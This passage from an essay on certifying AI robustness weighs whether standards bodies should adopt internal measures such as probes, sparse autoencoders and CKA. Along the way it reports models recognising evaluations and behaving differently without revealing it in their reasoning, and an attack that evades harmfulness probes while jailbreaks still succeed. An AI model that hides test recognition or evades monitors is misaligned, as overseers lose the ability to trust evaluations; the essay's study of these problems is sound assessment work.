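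An output test could not have produced this ranking. But the 43% figure doesn't show the direction or size of recognition's effect on behaviour, which is what an assessor most needs to know. A choice shaped by recognition could be a minor one or a decision not to deceive. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic barely estimates either the direction or the size. Reporting a suppression experiment alongside the figure would have partly filled this gap.

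Apollo Research (2026) argues that models' ability to recognize tests undermines the basis of evaluations, and that evaluators will find this recognition harder to detect as models get better at concealing it. The review *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a Mythos model that behaved as if it were being tested, with no sign of this in its written reasoning. Cases like this are the best argument for giving outside evaluators access to activations, since neither the final answer nor the reasoning reveals that the model has recognized a test.

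### Neurons or learned features

Each of these methods measures some unit of the network, and researchers have recently reopened the question of which unit to use. One option is the neuron, a single unit inside a layer. Early studies found neurons that responded to unrelated things. The most famous, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Sparse autoencoders became popular as a way to separate these concepts.

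In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original examples. Under the new explanation, the famous neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review).

Cammarata considers a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results in other models, including some with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most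 generous measure.

The 90% figure depends on what the analyst counts as one job and how weak an activation they include. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which an analyst could count as one topic or several. Cammarata warns against treating the percentage as precise. Many poles also remain unexplained. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with two poles, so 2% to 4% of the poles is between 65,000 and 131,000.

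Other researchers are less impressed. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Both objections could be right even if the 90% figure is correct, because knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

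A technical paper by Curt Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire measured how many neurons a model needs to process each token. In one model, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts active for that token, about 7.8%, and set the rest to zero. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. For example, the largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% and the smallest needed 37.9%. But the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so an analyst would have far more to explain.

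For an assessor, neurons have a practical advantage over learned features. They are part of the model being assessed, so two laboratories with the same weights and prompt will measure nearly the same activations. Learned features require an additional network, a sparse autoencoder, and someone has to train it, choose its size and defend those choices. If most neurons really are interpretable, a standard could refer to neurons instead and avoid disputes about the autoencoder.

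The objections to neuron coverage apply whether a neuron represents one concept or several, so the choice would not resolve them. Even if each neuron represented only one concept, a concept could still be spread over many neurons. Test recognition may be spread over hundreds, and a probe that adds up their activations would then still be the more convenient measure.

### Do activation measures predict robustness?

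Detecting deception or test recognition is different from measuring robustness. A probe could identify every deceptive answer without showing whether the model performs worse when a question contains typing errors. To show that activations can indicate robustness, researchers would have to use them to predict how far performance will fall under a perturbation, then check the prediction on models and perturbations they hadn't used before. Little work of this kind exists for language models.

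In the closest recent study, Patrick Haller and colleagues (2025) examined how language models represent true and false statements. They altered the statements with typing errors, rewording and other changes that preserve meaning, then measured how well three probing methods could still separate the true ones from the false. They tested four model families on five datasets. The methods' ability to do so collapsed as the wording became less like the models' training text.

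Haller and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for brittle benchmark scores. The finding is good evidence that perturbations can damage the internal representation as well as the answer. It doesn't establish that a model with more stable separability will lose less accuracy on a real task, and an assessor would need to know that to use the measure in place of testing.

In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied only the format of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, and found that Llama-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points. The more separable the formats were in the model's internal representation, the more its performance tended to vary between them. A developer could use this correlation to decide which tasks to test most thoroughly.

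Similarity measures have a weaker record. In 2021, Frances Ding and colleagues tested whether CKA and other such measures respond to internal differences that affect how networks behave, including their robustness to a change in the data, and ignore differences that don't. Each measure had its own weaknesses, a simple classical method did surprisingly well, and all the measures appeared to fail in some settings.

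The coverage-based jailbreak detector developed by Shide Zhou and colleagues doesn't rank models by how well they resist new attacks. An assessor who wants to know how typing errors or jailbreaks affect a model still has to test the model with them, and can then use its activations to investigate the failures.

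## What an internal measure needs before a certifier can rely on it

Testing laboratories already have rules for deciding whether a measurement is trustworthy. The main ones are in ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), usually called ISO/IEC 17025. Accreditation bodies use it to judge laboratories that test anything from drinking water to electrical cable. ISO sells the standard, but unofficial restatements of several clauses are free.

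*7.2.2 Validation of Methods* requires a method's performance to suit the customer's needs. The characteristics to check can include accuracy, uncertainty, selectivity, repeatability or reproducibility, and robustness against outside influences. A laboratory that changes a validated method must check whether the validation still holds. *Method validation*, a training page from the International Atomic Energy Agency, adds that laboratories must validate methods they develop themselves. They can do so by, for example, measuring a reference material of known composition or sending the same sample to several laboratories.

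A test for lead in drinking water shows what a certifier needs from a measure. The test measures a defined quantity, micrograms of lead per litre. A laboratory that tests the same bottle twice gets nearly the same result (repeatability), and a second laboratory gets nearly the same result as the first (reproducibility). The report states the uncertainty, and iron in the water doesn't affect the reading. The legal limit is based on evidence about how lead affects people.

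Internal measures of neural networks are laboratory-developed methods, so they would need the same validation. Unlike the lead test, they require a new instrument for each new model, because analysts train a probe or sparse autoencoder on that model's activations. There is also no reference sample with a known amount of deception. The nearest equivalent is a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a fault.

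An internal measure needs a precise definition. "The model's representation of urgency" is too vague to measure until someone specifies the layer, the tokens, the texts and the examples used to train the probe.

### Autoencoders that differ only in their random seed

Two laboratories that run the same probe on the same weights and prompts will get nearly the same score. Their scores can differ if each trains its own probe, because training starts from random values that depend on a number called the seed.

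Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both had about 33,000 features and saw the same data in the same order, differing only in their random seeds. Each feature has one list of weights for detecting it and another for rebuilding the activations. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two autoencoders twice, once using each list. They counted a feature as shared if both lists gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 46 degrees between the paired lists.

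Only 42% of the autoencoder's features were shared between training runs. A larger autoencoder, with 131,000 features and trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given run had no counterpart in any other run. Many unshared features were easy to interpret, so a convincing description of a feature doesn't show that another laboratory would find it.

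Later work makes this look less damaging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but this isn't directly comparable with the 42% because these autoencoders were smaller and the matching rule was looser. Few features were close to the average. Many appeared in almost every run, and a smaller group appeared in almost none.

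Unstable features mattered little to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active, and this still damaged the reconstruction much less. Unstable features tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments. As a group, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, which suggests that each run divides that region differently.

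A certifier could therefore accept only features that recur across autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues built autoencoders from the features that reappeared most often, and after brief further training, these autoencoders reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary ones. However, this approach requires training several autoencoders for every model, and it might discard important features, such as one that represents a rare fault. Such a feature would rarely be active, and unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

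More training data also helps make features reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Yet the 5-million-token version already reconstructed nearly as well as the reference. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that the features are reproducible, which has to be checked separately.

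Changes to the training method may also make features more stable. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports significantly better agreement between features learned from different random seeds for two common designs, and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) proposes a penalty on the weights.

Some agreement between autoencoders, though, is an artefact of shared starting weights. *Aligned Training* attributes the stability of one earlier design to this. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same seed, which probably explains an earlier report of good matches between layers. A standard could produce similar agreement between laboratories by prescribing a seed or giving everyone the same finished autoencoder. Their results would be repeatable, but the agreement would not be evidence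 that the model uses the features the autoencoders find.

A comparison between real laboratories would be a harder test than a change of seed, because each laboratory would also choose its own data and design. Ghosh and colleagues found that selecting varied activations instead of random ones produced features that were easier to describe in 79% of comparisons, but made reconstruction worse. Laboratories that disagreed about whether ease of description or reconstruction matters more would build different instruments.

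### Many perfect explanations of one network

An auditor may want to know how a network reaches its answers, which takes more than a list of features. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria for an explanation single out just one. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic compute XOR, including "A or B, and not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

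The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to check every subset of its units and connections. They found 85 subsets that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

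Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four tasks.

Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not extend from these toy networks to language models, although they think anyone who expects it to disappear should explain why. They also consider the practical reply that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control what the network does. A certifier could adopt this standard by limiting reports to claims that a second laboratory can check, such as "Removing this direction lowers the refusal rate by 10 points." This would rule out "The model refuses because it represents the request as dangerous," which names one cause when two laboratories could support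 rival causes equally well.

### Changing CKA without changing the answers

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of activations, is more repeatable because it needs no training. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA gave stable values with samples of 10,000 images, and confirmed this for the linear version with 500 repeated samples. A laboratory could therefore state how much its result depends on the choice of images.

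A precise CKA value can still be a poor guide to what a network does. Suppose a single unit has an activation of −1 for 50 prompts and 1 for another 50. In a second version of the network, one activation rises from 1 to 101 and the other 99 stay the same. The linear formula gives

CKA = 200² / (100 × 10,200) ≈ 0.04

which suggests almost no similarity. If the next layer uses only the sign of the activation, both versions give identical answers to all 100 prompts.

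Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that linear CKA has this sensitivity in general and then exploited it. They computed the CKA between every pair of layers in an image classifier, which gives a grid of values, and retrained the network to change the grid while preserving its outputs. They could make the layers look more or less alike, and they drew a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword in the grid. The classifier was 85.9% accurate before retraining, and with linear CKA its accuracy was between 85.3% and 85.7% afterward.

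High CKA values can also mislead. The early layers of a trained network had high CKA similarity to those of an untrained one, although the two responded to plainly different patterns. Davari and colleagues recommend using CKA alongside other measures and taking special care when the procedure that produced a model is unknown, as it often is to an outside certifier. A rule requiring an updated model to have a CKA of at least 0.9 with its predecessor would reject some harmless updates, and a developer could train a model to satisfy it.

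### Comparison with simpler methods

A new method should also be compared with existing methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They trained some probes on sparse autoencoder features and others directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. To imitate a practitioner, they chose the best probe for each task on one set of data and scored it on another, both with and without the autoencoder probes among the options.

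Having autoencoder probes available gave no consistent benefit, whether training data was plentiful, scarce or unbalanced. Across 60 tasks, autoencoder probes that combined information from every token won 19.6% of the time against ordinary probes that read only the last token. In a fairer comparison, where the ordinary probes could also combine tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

Eight of the tasks bear directly on robustness, because the test texts differed from the training texts. Autoencoder probes often generalized worse than ordinary ones. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, this dropped to 0.64, because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase. A measure of robustness has to keep working under the perturbation being tested. An assessor who used this feature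 to check whether the model still understood French requests could wrongly conclude that it didn't.

Kantamneni and colleagues present this as only one test of autoencoders' usefulness. Their tasks all involved concepts chosen in advance, so the results are weaker evidence about whether autoencoders can help find problems nobody thought to look for.

### Output benchmarks under the same rules

Benchmarks of a model's answers have faults too. CoLA is an established benchmark for judging whether English sentences are grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of its sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the official labels. Some of those votes may be wrong, since an earlier check by native speakers found only 13% disagreement. But if a quarter of the labels were wrong, a perfect judge of grammar would score 75%. In another dataset, for telling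 human writing from ChatGPT's, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a program could do well by checking only the last character.

Accuracy on a fixed list of questions is well defined if the prompt format and scoring rule are also fixed. Otherwise, laboratories could get very different results, as the 76-point effect of formatting on Llama-2-13B showed. The sampling uncertainty is easy to state, and is about 2 percentage points either way for a model that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The main weakness is validity, because a model may recognise the test or have seen the questions during training.

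Output tests have one advantage over internal measures, because a wrong answer to a misspelt question is already an example of the failure that concerns the certifier. A shift in activations is evidence of failure only if someone has shown that the two are linked. Output tests can still mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, so *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) goes too far in arguing that results from querying a system are guaranteed to reflect how it would behave in practice.

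### Rare faults and the meaning of a flag

As with the deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B, most of an accurate detector's flags can be wrong if faults are rare. If a probe catches 95% of faulty cases and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones, and 1 case in 1,000 is faulty, the share of its flags that are right is

(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087

or about 9%.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common the fault is. It would be 91% if 1 case in 10 were faulty, and 99% on a test set with equal numbers of faulty and sound cases. A validation report therefore needs to include the proportion of faulty cases in its test set and the proportion expected in use.

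The probe could still be very useful for choosing which cases people review. Out of 100,000 cases, they would read only the 1,094 flagged ones and find 95 of the 100 faulty ones. It would be a poor automatic filter, because it would block more than ten sound cases for every faulty one. For 90% of its flags to be right, it could flag only about 0.01% of sound cases. Demonstrating a rate that low takes roughly 30,000 sound cases with no false flags.

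A pass mark for a whole model is harder still to set. A model with no faults would have 1% of its cases flagged, and a model with 1 fault in 1,000 would have about 1.09% flagged. If a faultless model's writing style raised its false-flag rate to 1.1%, it would look worse than the faulty model. A certifier would therefore need to know each model's false-flag rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

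The same arithmetic applies to detectors that read only a model's answers.

### Weights, activations and training data

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an assessor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as selected activations. White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients, and lets the assessor fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers code, documents and training data.

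Assessors need only activations to apply a trained probe or compute CKA. To train an autoencoder, they need many more activations, from texts they choose. For steering, they need to change activations while the model runs. With the weights and enough computing power, they can do all of this without relying on the developer's figures. Some measures, including the coverage measures that compare each unit's activations with its range in training, also need the training data.

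Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An assessor could try to train a classifier to read from the model's activations whether a user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If every attempt failed, that would be stronger evidence against political sycophancy than a set of neutral-looking answers. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the assessor tried, since the activations might contain the information in a form the classifiers couldn't read.

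The case for black-box audits is that they work for any kind of model and carry less risk. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit but does not settle when assessors need more access.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose matching access to the confidence that an audit is meant to provide. They define four levels, with cost estimates that they call very uncertain:

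| Level | Access to the model | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable now |
| 2, moderate | Grey-box | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | White-box | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Weights, training data and checks of the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

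The proposal recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Though ambitious, it doesn't make internal measures part of the basic audit. Auditors at the second level could use a model's internals to investigate sandbagging, and comprehensive interpretability research appears only at the third.

The second level also includes a check that the audited model is the one the public uses. This check is particularly important for internal measures, because an update to the model can make a probe's earlier validation obsolete.

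### Access without handing over the model

Developers worry that auditors could leak a model or its trade secrets. A stolen model could help competitors and, once its safeguards are removed, people who want to misuse it. Brundage and colleagues add that export controls may prevent some foreign nationals from seeing certain information, and that an auditor who works for several companies could carry knowledge between them.

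Casper and colleagues warn that even if a developer blocks downloads of the weights, someone might reconstruct them from other internal data, such as the products of weights and activations. But they also point out that developers already trust employees with the same secrets and regularly hire researchers from each other, so auditors may not be a greater risk than employees.

Auditors could use an interface to run their own analyses on the developer's computers without copying the weights. OpenAI offered a limited commercial version of this by letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 remotely, but auditors would need a much more flexible interface to study activations. They could also develop their analysis on a mock model and then submit it to run on the real one.

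A stricter technique uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the computer's operator can't read. The evaluator's tests run on the developer's model inside it, so neither side sees the other's secrets. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have taken part in trials of this kind using PySyft, an open-source framework, on Nvidia H100 chips. The trials used only small systems not in commercial use, so they don't show that the method can handle a full autoencoder study of a frontier model.

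Auditors can also work on the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities. To protect confidential information, companies planning a merger let a separate "clean team" examine the records, and financial auditors accept legal penalties for disclosure. On-site work gives auditors the most freedom to follow up an unexpected result, but it is expensive and requires the developer's cooperation every day.

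### Five roles for an internal measure

How much validation a measure needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. Ranked from least to most demanding, the possible roles are:

| Role | Cost of a wrong reading | Validation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Research aid | Wasted work | A method that others can follow |
| Trigger for more testing | Unnecessary tests, or a missed chance to add some | Better than chance at finding problems, at a tolerable rate of false alarms |
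| Comparison between versions | Choosing the worse version | Repeatability, stated uncertainty, and evidence that the measure ranks versions correctly |
| Supporting evidence in a safety case | Too much confidence in the system | Validity for the exact claim and model, confirmed by a second team |
| Pass-or-fail limit | Approving an unsafe model or rejecting a sound one | All of the above, agreement between laboratories, a justified threshold and resistance to manipulation |

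A trigger ranks low because it only adds tests. The 9% probe would be good enough for this role if people had the capacity to check its flags. But if a developer cancels planned tests because the probe flagged nothing, the developer is using that result as evidence of safety and has to justify it as in a safety case.

Comparing two versions of a network is easier than judging one on its own because some errors affect both versions equally and cancel out. Fine-tuning can make those errors unequal. If an assessor trained a probe on the old version's activations, a lower score for the new version may mean only that the probe no longer fits. The assessor can test for this by training a second probe on the new version's activations and checking both probes on the same labelled cases.

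In a safety case, the measure doesn't have to be conclusive, because it can be one of several pieces of evidence. But it is meant to increase confidence that the system is safe, and unwarranted confidence is more dangerous than an unnecessary test. An assessor should therefore ask how strong the case would be without it.

A pass-or-fail limit on an internal measure needs a basis similar to that of the limit for lead in water. For typing errors, someone would have to take the measure on many models, record how much accuracy each one loses when its input contains typing errors, and show that models that pass reliably lose less than an agreed amount. They would then have to repeat this with models not used to set the limit, including some that developers had trained to pass it.

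## The arguments over standardising internal measures now

No internal measure has yet met the conditions for a pass-or-fail limit. Standards bodies could still require a probe or a similarity score now, or they could mention it as an option or leave it out.

The case for waiting is that a published standard would fix one version of a method, companies would build tools and training around that version, and standards bodies would be slow to revise it. Meanwhile, developers would learn to improve their scores without making their systems more robust. If the standard also conferred a presumption of conformity, a good score would then legally protect systems that aren't robust.

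### A password formula that outlasted its evidence

Much of this happened with passwords. In 2004 NIST published a guideline with a formula for how hard passwords are to guess. The first character counted for 4 bits and the next seven for 2 bits each, and a rule requiring capitals and non-letters added 6 more. A rule demanding eight characters of this mixed kind therefore scored

4 + 7 × 2 + 6 = 24 bits

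or about 17 million guesses. "Passw0rd" satisfies the rule, and an attacker who starts with common passwords will try it very early.

NIST acknowledged at the time that it had little data on the passwords people choose. It wrote the guideline for federal agencies, but many companies adopted similar rules. Users met them by putting a capital letter at the start and a digit at the end. In 2010, Matt Weir and colleagues tested the formula on leaked passwords and concluded that it was not a valid measure of security. NIST dropped the formula in 2017 and advised against requiring a mix of character types. Bill Burr, the guideline's main author, told the *Wall Street Journal* that year that he regretted much of the advice. The 2024 edition of the payment-card industry's security standard still required both letters and digits.

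The formula lasted 13 years, seven of them after researchers had published good evidence against it. One case can't show how often this happens, and people are more likely to remember early standards that failed. Waiting would also have caused problems, since agencies needed some rule for passwords in 2004.

### How much of the chain has evidence

Laboratories need a common definition to compare results, and a measurement standard provides one by fixing the method. Standardising internal measures now risks fixing the wrong details, because researchers still disagree about basic ones, such as whether to measure neurons or learned features.

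There is less evidence that an industry would form around an internal measure. Neuron coverage was included in a syllabus for software testers, but few commercial tools support it. No public standard requires a measure of activations, so predictions of how companies would respond to such a requirement are conjecture.

Slow revision is better documented. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that setting a European standard takes six years on average, and that the Commission wants to cut this to four. Sparse autoencoders for language models attracted wide attention only in 2023. A standard begun that year would appear in 2029 at the current average pace, or in 2027 at the Commission's target. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), Ola Adach of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology,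 names poor adaptation to fast-moving technologies, particularly software, as a weakness of the current EU system, and also mentions uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards.

Researchers have shown that developers can optimise the number an internal measure produces, but not that they do so in certification. Suppose a probe reads only the first of two units. Its score is s = a₁ − 1, and a score above zero indicates that the model recognises a test. If recognition produces activations of (2, 0), the score is 1. If a developer swapped the two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the activations would become (0, 2) and the score would fall to −1, but every output would stay the same.

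An assessor can defeat this trick by training a new probe on the finished model, so a standard should prescribe how to train the probe rather than a fixed set of weights. Retraining doesn't solve every problem. In 2024 Luke Bailey and colleagues optimised inputs so that a model complied with harmful requests while its activations looked harmless. The attack could often reduce the share of harmful cases that harmfulness probes detected from 100% to 0%, while 90% of the jailbreaks still worked. The study concerned attackers evading a monitor, but a certificate would give developers a motive to use similar methods.

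Developers can also game output tests, for example by training a model on the benchmark's questions, so gaming is a reason not to rely on any single published measure. It is a stronger objection to internal measures because their link to real failures is already weaker.

Settled law supports the last claim. An authority can still challenge a product that has a presumption of conformity, but it has to show what is wrong with the product.

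The EU has safeguards against citing a bad standard. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission says that it reviews each standard before citing it, and that about a dozen officials practised by reviewing all the AI drafts in February 2025. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object formally, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. But the Commission says that it may not interfere in the technical content if a standard meets its legal objectives. Reviewers would have to recognise an unreliable probe as a legal failing, which would require specialist knowledge.

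The legal-cover argument is still hypothetical for general-purpose models, because the Commission hasn't requested harmonised standards for them. It could apply sooner to high-risk systems, whose postponed duties begin in December 2027.

### The case for acting now

Leaving internal measures out of standards would also have lasting effects, because companies build tools and train staff around output tests too, and standards bodies revise those tests just as slowly. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a standard based only on outputs could entrench a measure with a known weakness. In Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing test-related directions in the model's internal representations sometimes increased misbehaviour.

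Supporters of waiting can reply that a wrong answer, unlike an unusual activation, is direct evidence of failure, and that a committee can add an internal measure later. But a later measure would have to displace established practice. This argument for acting now is strongest for test recognition and deception. It is much weaker for typing errors or fog, where output tests work reasonably well and little evidence connects activations to lost accuracy.

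Another argument is that shared terms and reporting formats would let results accumulate. If the correlation between a fall in a probe's accuracy and a fall in the model's own accuracy is 0.5, a study needs about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If the correlation is 0.3, it needs about 85. Few laboratories will test that many models, but ten laboratories that tested three each could pool their results if they used the same perturbations and definitions.

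Internal measures can rarely be compared across papers at present, because papers define boundary coverage in different ways and studies of sparse autoencoders use different rules for deciding when two features match. A common format could spread a poor definition as easily as a good one. Recording the raw results along with the summary score would reduce that risk, because analysts could recalculate the score once the definition improved.

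One argument for standardising internal measures now is that developers won't give assessors activations unless a standard requires it. This has some merit, since companies that build on another firm's model now get only the access they can negotiate. But a rule can require access without prescribing a measurement. The Commission's 2026 rules on evaluating general-purpose models already allow evaluators to obtain weights and leave the choice of method open. The need for access is therefore a good reason to standardise the conditions of access, but not a particular probe.

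### Where NIST put interpretability

The most explicit official judgement of which topics are ready for standardisation is NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (NIST AI 100-5, 2024). It sorts topics by how widely people recognise the need for a standard, how much international involvement would help, how much timely delivery matters, and whether enough scientific groundwork exists. NIST applied these criteria qualitatively.

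The top tier contains topics that are urgent and at least partly ready for standardisation. They include terminology, testing methods and metrics, risk management, and ways for developers to share information about their systems, such as model cards. The middle tier contains topics that need more scientific work or maturity. These include test datasets and conformity assessment, which has to wait for the standards that systems will be assessed against. Interpretability and explainability techniques are in the lowest tier, for topics that need "significant foundational work".

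NIST's reason for this placement is that researchers have proposed many techniques for explaining AI systems but haven't established empirically how useful each one is for different purposes. NIST says standards discussions should also consider whether testing and transparency could bring similar benefits. It warns that a standard that gets ahead of the science may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent".

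The plan is weaker evidence about activation measures than it first appears. NIST defines interpretability as helping people understand how to act on a system's output, and explainability as providing information about how the system reached that output. Researchers who study the internals of language models use "interpretability" to mean something closer to NIST's "explainability". A measure of how typing errors change activations could also count as a testing method, which the plan places in its top tier.

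That wouldn't make it ready, because NIST divides the top tier further. It considers general testing methods and tests for bias mature enough for standards work, but says red teaming and measuring how well safeguards hold up may need more research first. Some output-based methods were therefore not ready either, and anyone who cites the plan to justify delaying internal measures should apply the same test to those methods.

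The plan has been updated only once, in April 2025, and the ranking did not change. Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) describe the updates as minor and editorial. NIST had expected that readiness would need reassessing as knowledge grew, and the evidence has changed considerably since 2024. Internal measures are now needed more urgently because models can recognise when they are being tested. However, autoencoders trained with different random seeds agree poorly, which supports NIST's caution about the foundations.

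Nobody knows much about whether AI standards achieve their aims, either. A 2026 NIST report sketches how to find out, by identifying a standard's inputs, activities, outcomes and goals and measuring them before, during and after the standard's development. For a standard on an internal measure, this would mean recording how often assessors missed serious faults before the standard existed, to allow comparison afterwards.

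### Layered standards and a living repository

Vague robustness standards can also give false assurance. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that existing and planned standards are too generic to guide providers. They say a robustness claim has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and under which perturbations. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

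Two medical studies used convolutional neural networks, a common type of image classifier. In one, researchers classified kidney cancer from tissue slides and tested the network with six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, training the network on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and testing it on American ones. Both studies compared AUROC before and after the change, but a developer who applied one study's test to the other's network would have checked for the wrong threat.

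Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards. General standards would set principles and vocabulary, and standards for each domain would list the relevant perturbations, their causes and possible remedies. Below these, the European standards bodies would maintain a repository of recommended tests, metrics, thresholds and benchmarks. Providers could share their experience and propose methods, but these methods would remain informative until an official update adopted them.

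Tamponi and colleagues don't discuss measuring activations, but the repository would suit such methods. An entry for a probe could list the model and perturbation it worked on, and a later entry could record its failure on another. A repository might have recorded the experimental evidence against neuron coverage years before a revised standard did.

Quality control remains an open problem. A developer could propose a measure on which its own models do well, and a long list of unvetted methods would let providers choose whichever gives the best result. The standards bodies would need the authority to mark a method as discredited, and reviewers who can reproduce the results. Tamponi and colleagues ask for each method's limitations to appear beside it, which would allow for such a mark, but they don't describe how methods would be removed.

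### Who writes the standards and who can read them

The people best able to specify an internal measure mostly work for companies that build or study models, and those companies may benefit from the choice of measure. Outsiders can take this into account only if they know who the standard's drafters work for.

The public often can't find out who writes European AI standards. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work, and asked for the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents to be made public. The European Commission replied that seven of its officials were registered as observers on the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, but that they don't draft the standards.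 It had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations and didn't receive agendas and minutes directly.

On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided that there was no maladministration by the Commission (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to bring in more of civil society. But Anjinho also stressed that transparency matters in making measures that will play a key role in applying EU law, and suggested ways for the Commission to press the standards bodies for more of it.

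The decision doesn't confirm the claim that large companies dominate the committee, and it doesn't oblige the standards bodies to publish anything. Secrecy about who wrote a definition may do limited harm for a familiar output test, since outsiders can often run the test themselves. It matters more for an activation measure, because few people outside the developer have the access to check whether the definition favours one kind of model.

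In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three business organisations also call for stronger representation of small and medium-sized firms, though they welcome the aims of the Commission's reform. An internal measure could be particularly hard on such firms, because many use models whose weights they don't have.

Finished standards can also be hard to access. Tamponi and colleagues note that copyright restricts access to the ISO/IEC definition of robustness, so researchers often rely on other definitions. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, but the ruling doesn't make every ISO/IEC document free. Researchers can't easily test a method they can't read, and internal measures need outside testing more than most methods do.

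### Instruments short of a required measure

Standards bodies have several options between ignoring internal measures and requiring one. The options differ in how much they specify and how easily the bodies can undo a mistake.

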